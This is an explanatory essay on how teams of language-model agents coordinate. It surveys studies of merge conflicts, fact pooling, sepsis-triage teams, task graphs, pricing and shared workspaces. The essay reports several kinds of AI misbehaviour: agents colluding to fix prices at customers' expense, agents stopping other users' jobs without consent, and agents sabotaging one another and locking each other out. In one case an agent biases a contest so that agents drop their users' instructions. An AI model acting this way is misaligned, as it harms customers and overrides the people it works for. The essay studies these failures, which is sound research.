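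Agents can reasonably avoid conflicts by keeping to their own files, and many social laws work in much the same way. But the parts of a game have to fit together, and all the groups produced bad games with baffling interfaces, whether or not their prompts assigned roles or put one agent in charge. The merge rate therefore measures how well agents avoid code conflicts, not how good a product they can make together.

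In a third experiment, agents had to pool what they knew. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. The facts they all know favour Ann, but each agent also knows something the others don't, and the facts taken together favour Ben. Anthropic gave groups of four agents decisions like this about hiring, investment and buying property, and let them talk before they voted. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups built on Mythos 5 chose the better option by majority in about 85% of cases, while the other models' groups did so in 17% to 36%, less than the 50% expected from choosing at random.

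More concern for the group may not have helped, because none of the agents had anything to gain from a bad decision. They needed something closer to the duty to inform in Cohen and Levesque's theory of teamwork. An agent that has information in Ben's favour must recognise that the others lack it and that it matters. The others must then give it enough weight to change their minds.

An agent that believed every unusual report would be better at pooling facts but easier to deceive. Anthropic also had agents choose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. When this source lied most, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

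### Identical agents make identical choices

Copies of one model in similar circumstances tend to make the same choice, even when they have a huge number of options. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, more than half chose either a compiler or a ray tracer, a program that draws realistic images by simulating light. Although the agents could have talked to one another, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

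Similarity is a disadvantage whenever agents need to do different things, as in the two-task game, and it is dangerous when they share something scarce. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Universalisation would have helped here, because the best common policy was for everyone to make requests less often. It would have helped the agents choose different branch names only if they used a common rule, such as each adding its own serial number.

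Similarity doesn't guarantee superrational cooperation either, because agents still have to recognise that they are alike and choose accordingly. Anthropic's agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication and settled on the same strategy, but they all defected at the same time.

Similarity can be useful when agents need to match. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes experiments by Ariel Flint and colleagues in which randomly paired agents each picked a word and earned a reward for choosing the same one. The agents saw only their own recent rounds and did not know they belonged to a larger group. A shared word could still spread through the whole population, much as conventions emerge in Skyrms's models.

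Some populations settled on a word that their members individually disfavoured, and some populations of agents with no preference reliably settled on the same one of two equally good words. Larger populations were more predictable, but the size at which the outcome became practically certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Tests of a single agent, or even a small group, may therefore not predict which convention a large population will adopt.

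Agents outside the laboratory will have different instructions and histories, and often different underlying models. Anthropic expects them to vary more than its test agents did, but less than people would in the same situation. As a remedy, it suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, though whether this works depends on their instructions and on how inclined the model is to collaborate. Communication also has risks when agents serve rival owners. Anthropic's agents, for example, used a private channel to fix prices.

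### Jobs that nobody takes

People in a group often leave a problem for someone else to deal with, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for this in teams of Claude models. In their clearest example, agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

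Srinivasan and colleagues made sure that no program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to $1,445 even with no unnecessary treatment. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up for lower costs.

In some runs, a single agent did the whole job. In others, a manager divided it among eight programmers, who could not message one another. All the agents in a team used the same model, but the teams' programs often missed far more cases than the single agents' did.

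| Model | Sepsis: change in share of cases caught |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 points |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 points |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 points |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 point |

More capable models did not always have a larger gap. In another task, agents built a news recommender that had to balance popularity against avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview's gap was 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. An operator therefore can't use tests of one agent, or a team's record on a different task, to predict how safe the team will be.

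Srinivasan and colleagues used another language model to read the transcripts and record what the agents did. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on patient data, so they less often discovered that it missed sick patients. Teams that did discover this were less likely to try to fix it. Averaged over the models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than a team. After adjusting for whether anyone tested the program, discovered harm and attempted a repair, the difference fell to 4 points.

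This is good evidence that diffusion of responsibility explains much of the gap in the sepsis task, although a statistical adjustment can't prove the cause. The explanation is weaker for the news recommender, where these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. A larger gap means that the team made a different trade-off than its model makes when working alone, not that it failed at everything. For example, a program that treats fewer patients also costs less.

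Srinivasan and colleagues tried telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem it noticed. They also tried a group chat and reviews by other agents, including reviews that focused on safety. None of these measures consistently brought the teams back to the single agent's level, though the chat helped some models in the sepsis task.

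Making one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file, was more effective. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. The specification seems to have worked by making agents' individual decisions more cautious, and did little to make them test the program or notice harm. A similar arrangement, with an independent ethics lead, raised the ethical scores of Opus 4.1 teams that wrote consulting proposals.

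These results resemble the two-task game. If testing the finished program is everyone's job, each agent can assume that another will do it. Naming a lead determines who should do it, which goodwill shared equally by all the agents does not. The programmers' plan was also weaker than Grosz and Kraus's theory requires, because they carried out their own steps without clearly intending that the others' steps succeed too.

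### Timing and communication

The agents in *Aligning AI Teams* mostly worked on separate pieces of code. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* tests agents that also have to act at the right moment. Teams of three explore a simulated world, gather materials, make tools, build and fight. Some tasks require two or three agents to act on the same target in the same time step. In others, one agent starts a job and another must finish it within a short period. Each agent is a specialist, but the others can attempt its work, with a lower chance of success.

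The 13 models in this test, none of them from the Claude family, earned an average of only about 6% of the available reward. On the hardest setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 17.5% of the reward for coordination, about the same as agents trained in this world for a billion steps. GPT-5.4 earned 11.8% of the reward on tasks that needed no coordination, close to Gemini's 13.8%, but only 4.2% of the reward for coordination. The benchmark is hard for people too. Three of its designers earned 22% of the total reward in a two-hour session on the hardest setting, though they used only 455 of the 10,000 available steps.

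Models did better at handing over a job than at acting simultaneously. On tasks that required everyone to act at once, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, collected 18% of the reward, and the next-best models collected 9%. This fits Halpern and Moses's account, in which guaranteed simultaneous action requires common knowledge and looser timing requires less. The agents also have to reach the right places at the right time, so knowledge is not the only obstacle.

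Communication made the largest difference. Without it, Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5% to 5.3%, and the score of Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open model, fell from 8.8% to 3.8%. Their scores on other tasks changed much less. Gemini's messages more often included what teammates should do and when. It also kept better plans in its private notes, and its coordination score dropped to 13.1% when it could not keep notes.

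Teams of different models coordinated worse than their members did with copies of themselves. All six mixed teams had coordination scores below the average for their three members' single-model teams, by a mean of 3.3 points, although most did slightly better on other tasks. Six teams is a small sample, but the result agrees with the failures in the Cat and Dog game, where different models relied on different codes. Roles also mattered. A team of Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Gemma models scored 5.0% with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6% with Gemini as the miner.

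### Teams as distributed computers

Computer engineers have long had to make many processors work together, and Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, apply their theories to language models. One of these theories is Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a job can get when more processors share it. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel and there are n processors, the greatest possible speedup is

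S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

With five processors, a job that is 90% parallel can run at most 3.6 times as fast as it would on one. The limit is 1.7 times if half the job is parallel, and 1.2 times if only a fifth is. If half the work must be done in sequence, even an unlimited number of processors can at most double the speed.

Mieczkowski and colleagues gave teams of up to five agents coding projects with 20 subtasks each, and varied how many subtasks depended on earlier ones. When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, the teams' speedups broadly followed the law. Teams sped up most on highly parallel projects, though usually by less than the theoretical maximum, and hardly at all on highly sequential ones. The law limits the speedup even when coordination is perfect, so a team that finishes only slightly faster than one agent has not necessarily coordinated badly.

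In a second experiment, the agents had to divide the subtasks among themselves.

| Median result | Subtasks assigned in advance | Agents choose subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests along the way | 4 | 19 |
| Extra time taken by the slowest agent in a round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

The teams that divided the work themselves were typically slower than a single agent. Their members edited the same file at once, overwrote one another's code, or started a subtask before the work it depended on was ready. They also sent more messages and had more rounds in which they finished nothing. The agents lacked matching expectations about who would do what, and none of these failures suggests that they were unwilling to cooperate. Assigning the work in advance supplies those expectations, as a social law does.

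Fixed assignments had a disadvantage too, because the rest of the team had to wait for a slow agent. When agents could choose their subtasks, faster ones picked up work that others had not finished. On highly sequential projects with assigned subtasks, teams used nearly six times as many tokens as a single agent on average, but worked only 1.13 times as fast. The agents in these experiments were always copies of one model, and the dependencies between subtasks were clear from the start, so the results may not apply to projects where agents have to discover the dependencies as they work.

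### Organising a team

Designers can give agents a plan that the agents revise as they work. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, 2026) presents LATTE, a system in which five agents share a chart of the subtasks and their dependencies. A lead agent draws up the first version. The workers can propose new subtasks as they discover them and claim any that are ready to start, and the system resolves competing claims. The lead approves changes to the chart and can give a stalled subtask to another agent.

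In tests on data analysis, debugging and extending a software library, LATTE's average accuracy was 80%, compared with 74% for agents that organised themselves without a chart and 70% for workers under a conventional leader. Its accuracy on the library task was only 40%. LATTE also used the fewest tokens, little more than half as many as the second-lowest method, in which the lead fixed the chart at the start. The shared chart does a similar job to the text files that Carlini's agents used to claim their tasks, but it also records which tasks have to wait for others.

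Teams can also learn how to organise themselves. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Zou, 2026) describes teams that used a small set of practice problems to learn strategies for dividing roles and sharing information. They then applied these strategies, unchanged, to new problems in mathematics and physics.

| Method | Average accuracy on five problem sets |
|---|---|
| Strongest team member alone | 48.8% |
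| Strongest member with as much computation as the team | 58.7% |
| Always picking a correct answer if any member has one | 59.0% |
| Self-organising team | 66.7% |

More computation explains only some of the team's advantage. Even a perfect judge choosing among the members' independent answers would have done worse than the team, so the members must have solved some problems together that none had solved alone.

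Across eight problem sets, teams gained most where their members could tell correct reasoning from incorrect once they saw it. This may help explain why other groups did so badly at pooling facts. A single fact in favour of the less popular candidate is easy to dismiss, unlike a correct step in a proof, which can convince everyone who checks it.

Some useful habits have also appeared in much larger groups without anyone requiring them. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week project in which 936 agents, working for 35 human laboratories, wrote and reviewed research. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours of announcing them. The agents could check one another's claims by running the code, which again made mistakes easier to recognise. They were less good at producing new ideas.

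Groups that reach agreement too early may never consider the right idea. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) draw on research about human organisations to address this problem. They tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Independent agents solved 35% of them and an ordinary team of four solved 57%. A team that worked in phases solved 78%. It first explored alternative lines of reasoning, then had a group of agents check each promising answer.

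There were so few problems that each one changes the score by more than four points, but the phased organisation still solved about ten more than the independent agents. The model was the same throughout, so the improvement did not come from a more capable or more willing agent.

In another test, Lattimer and colleagues organised the same ten agents either as one group or as separate teams. Which structure did better depended on the task, and the better one gained up to 13 percentage points.

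## Whose payoffs the agents should count

The agents in those teams shared one task and one score, so their designers did not have to decide whose interests to count. That decision becomes necessary when agents work for different people or affect anyone outside the group. All four alternatives to individual rationality let an agent consider payoffs other than its own, but none of them determines whose. A designer could have the agents count only their own payoffs, the interests of the people they act for, or those of everyone their actions affect.

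These boundaries can lead to different actions. Suppose two shops sell the same product through pricing agents. Each unit costs a shop $4, and at a price of p dollars the shops together sell 20 − p units a day. The shops' engineers trained the agents to maximise revenue, the total amount customers pay, because it is easier to measure than profit. Customers gain when they pay less than the product is worth to them. At a price of $10, for example, ten customers gain an average of $5 each.

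| Price at both shops | Revenue | Profit | Customers' gain | Profit plus customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $64 | $0 | $128 | $128 |
| $10 | $100 | $60 | $50 | $110 |
| $12 | $96 | $64 | $32 | $96 |

The best price is $10 if the agents count only their own payoffs, $12 if they count the shop owners' profits, and $4 if they also count the customers' payoffs.

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* would describe the gap between $10 and $12 as a problem of control, in which agents fail to act in line with the preferences of the people they represent. It distinguishes this from a problem of cooperation, in which the agents fail to work well together. If both problems were solved, the owners would be satisfied and the customers would pay $12.

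### Coordination at the customers' expense

Competition can protect customers even if no agent cares about them. If the two agents maximise profit and meet only once, each gains by slightly undercutting the other until the price is close to $4. Individual rationality then produces the best outcome when everyone affected is counted, but the worst for the owners. The dilemma game has the same structure if "cooperate" means keeping the price high, so customers benefit when both agents defect.

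Agents that meet repeatedly can avoid this competition. In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods over several rounds. They all paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. One agent argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", which counted the sellers' interests but not the buyers'.

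When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Anthropic counts this as collusion too. Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an agreed minimum price, because competition also pushes identical sellers towards the same price. The way to tell the two apart is to check how far the price stays above the wholesale cost.

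Language-model agents do not always collude. In markets made up only of these agents, *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found prices near the monopoly level under some configurations and at the competitive equilibrium under others. The competitive configurations gave agents summaries of past prices and let them see their rivals' prices, which apparently made it harder to coordinate on high prices. A designer can therefore influence prices by changing the information an agent receives, without changing its goal.

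*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) studies large batteries that sell electricity in Australia's electricity market. Many owners leave the bidding to software, and two systems, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, run two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software provider is known. Eschenbaum looked for cases where a battery held back electricity it could have sold at a profit. He recalculated the market's result as if the battery had offered that electricity, then compared what its owner would have gained with what rival owners' batteries using the same software would have lost.

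He used these comparisons to estimate the weight that each battery's bids placed on those rivals' profits, which is the α of weighted concern applied to competing firms. During the evening peak the estimate was close to 1, so the software bid almost as if a single company owned all the batteries. The effect appeared only where one provider's software controlled more than about 30% of the battery capacity near the market price. To check that the result was not a coincidence, Eschenbaum built 500 comparison groups of similar batteries with different software, and none explained the bids as well.

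The estimated cost to consumers is modest, at about $5.5 million a year, and assumes that all other bids would have stayed the same. The study doesn't establish that anyone intended the result, but it does show that equal concern among agents can harm people outside the group. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews earlier field evidence that supports this. In local German markets with two competing petrol stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

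Competition law covers only part of this problem. American renters accused landlords of fixing rents through RealPage's pricing software. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that a federal court has approved a settlement, but this does not decide whether the landlords broke the law. The agents that matched prices without a private channel would be even harder to prosecute because, as Linklaters' *Agentic AI* explains, behaving alike without an agreement is not in itself unlawful. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) may be able to remedy such problems through a market investigation, without first establishing that the firms reached an understanding, as its *AI and collusion frontiers opportunities and challenges* (2026) explains.

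### One agent for everyone or one agent each

Agents that count only the people they act for still face a difficulty when those people want different things. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single agent that served every user with a team in which each user had their own agent. The team's agents had no built-in shared goal, but they could message one another. The researchers tested five models on 77 scenarios in four settings:

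- **Computing budget.** Between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight budget that was too small for all their jobs.
- **Merge queue.** Four programmers each wanted a bug fix added to shared code before a release, but there was not enough time to test every fix.
- **Clinic.** Urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. To succeed, the agents had to book the urgent patient in time and find a new appointment for the routine patient they displaced.
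- **Group orders.** Between 4 and 16 people shared a food order or a booking, and one of them made a particular request, such as having only a side dish.

The single agent did better in every setting. For the two Claude models, the averages in the first three settings were as follows, as a share of the best possible result:

| Setting | Opus 5: one agent for all | Opus 5: one agent each | Sonnet 5: one agent for all | Sonnet 5: one agent each |
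|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the group orders, the single agent honoured the particular request about twice as often as the teams did. Some of these requests concerned safety, such as eating early because of a medication schedule, and the teams did worse on those too.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of divided loyalty, because the single agent differs from the team both in serving everyone and in seeing everyone's requests. The agents' behaviour gives a better idea of what went wrong, which varied from one setting to another.

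With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 members, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Other agents were too forceful. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. An agent that cared only about the total might therefore approve of stopping a minor job to make room for a vital one, but the user who lost the minor job would have good reason to complain.

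In the clinic, Opus 5 agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day when they could have moved a routine appointment. They may have done this out of concern for the routine patients, but the motive can't be determined from the results. Missing information was usually not the reason. In scenarios where the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end for 80% of the patients Opus 5 failed.

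Timing was a bigger problem in the group orders. The request was sent to the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of completed runs, but it arrived before the order in only 47% to 67%, depending on the model. Agents that had it before ordering honoured it 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% for those that did not. At least one agent overrode another user's request in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of runs. In more than half of the Claude runs, an agent also made a claim about a person without evidence. Paliskara and colleagues do not conclude that the overriding or the unsupported claims caused the poor results.

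Different remedies worked in different settings.

| Setting | What helped | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | A lead agent told to rank jobs by value | Better than the single agent with 4 or 8 users, but not with 16 |
| Merge queue | A lead, a stated order of priority, and dropping the last fix | 97% for both Claude models |
| Clinic | Instructions to book urgent patients the same day, use information from any caller, and book before ending the call | 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5 |
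| Group orders | Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages | Rescued 73.1% of failed Opus 5 runs and 62.3% of failed Sonnet 5 runs |

Simply rerunning the failed group orders fixed 45.5% of them for Opus 5 and 30.3% for Sonnet 5. Letting only a lead agent place the order did no better, although a lead had been very useful with the computing budget.

With the right instructions, the clinic teams did better than the single agent, so giving each user an agent doesn't have to harm the group. Most of the remedies that worked either told the agents whose needs came first or made them read what others had asked for. In the merge queue, Opus 5 agents that knew the order of priority did about as well without a lead as with one. But Paliskara and colleagues point out that shared workspaces often have no lead and no common instructions. They suggest research on training agents to consider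 the welfare of other agents and their users.

### Instructions that cannot all be followed

The users in those settings could often compromise, but Anthropic also tested a case with less room for it. A program ran on a shared machine, and three copies of one model each had to rewrite it in a different programming language. At first, no copy knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model and gave the agents four hours each time.

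With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage one another's work. Some runs ended by force, when one agent locked the others out, while other runs ended when all but one agent gave up or all three agreed to a truce. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled.

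Agents can have a high rate of truces and still use force before making them. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force before restoring the others' access and making a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action faster.

Truces also differed in how they treated the users. In many, the agents removed their harmful code, explained that their instructions conflicted, and asked a human to intervene. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. The agent whose assigned language was Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

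If we count only the agents' payoffs, the contest succeeded, because it ended a destructive conflict on terms that all three accepted. It looks worse if we also count the users' payoffs. At least two users could not have had what they asked for, but they might have preferred to choose the language themselves. They might also have objected to a contest that one competitor had tried to bias. Asking a human would have taken longer, but it would have left the decision to the users whose instructions conflicted.

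### Narrow and wide boundaries

The main argument for having each agent serve only its own user is accountability. If an agent has one user, that person can compare what it did with what they asked for. UK guidance, as Pinsent Masons describes it, makes firms accountable for what their AI agents do, even when another company supplies the agents. In a statement on Meta's personal agent Muse, the CMA (2026) says that consumer law requires businesses to protect their customers' interests appropriately and act in good faith. An agent that secretly gave up its user's booking to help a stranger would be hard to reconcile with those duties.

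Agents are also more predictable when they count fewer people's payoffs. A user who asks for the cheapest flight can check whether the agent found it, but cannot easily check how the agent weighed the interests of thousands of other travellers. When agents are responsible for everyone's interests, it can also happen that none of them takes up that responsibility, as in the teams without a safety lead in *Aligning AI Teams*.

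The argument for also counting the payoffs of people the agents don't represent is that loyal agents can seriously harm them. The pricing agents did nothing against their owners' interests, as long as nobody prosecuted the owners. The CMA warns that advanced systems told to maximise profits may learn to reach coordinated outcomes even if no human intends it. Owners can't be relied on to prevent this, because they profit from it.

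Counting customers in full is unlikely to appeal to the owners, however. In the example of the two shops, it leads to a price of $4 and no profit at all. A smaller weight is more realistic. If the agents jointly maximise profit plus w times the customers' gain, the best price is

p = (24 − 20w)/(2 − w)

With w = 0, this gives a price of $12. With w = 1/2, the price is about $9.33. The owners' profit then falls by about $7, from $64 to about $57, while the customers' gain rises by about $25, from $32 to about $57. Competition would serve the customers better than this limited concern for them, since it would bring the price down to about $4.

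Both boundaries are hard to design for. An agent that serves one user has to know which concessions the user would accept and when to ask. Laws and the rules of the platforms where agents meet then have to protect everyone else. A wider boundary requires the designer to decide who counts, estimate how each action affects them, and choose the weights. Current training methods are not well suited to the wider boundary. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* explains that standard training assumes a single user and combines different people's wishes into one score, which makes it hard for a model to represent several users or weigh their interests against each other.

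A designer can also combine the two by having an agent serve its user within limits that protect other people. The designer might forbid the agent to discuss prices with competitors, stop another user's job without consent, or abandon an instruction without asking. These limits work like social laws and are easier to check than a weighted sum of everyone's interests. They are less useful against harm that no single forbidden action causes. A rule against responding to rivals' prices, for example, would prevent competition as well as collusion. For bidding software, a provider could instead use a test like Eschenbaum's to check whether the software turns down profitable sales for one client to protect another client's profits.
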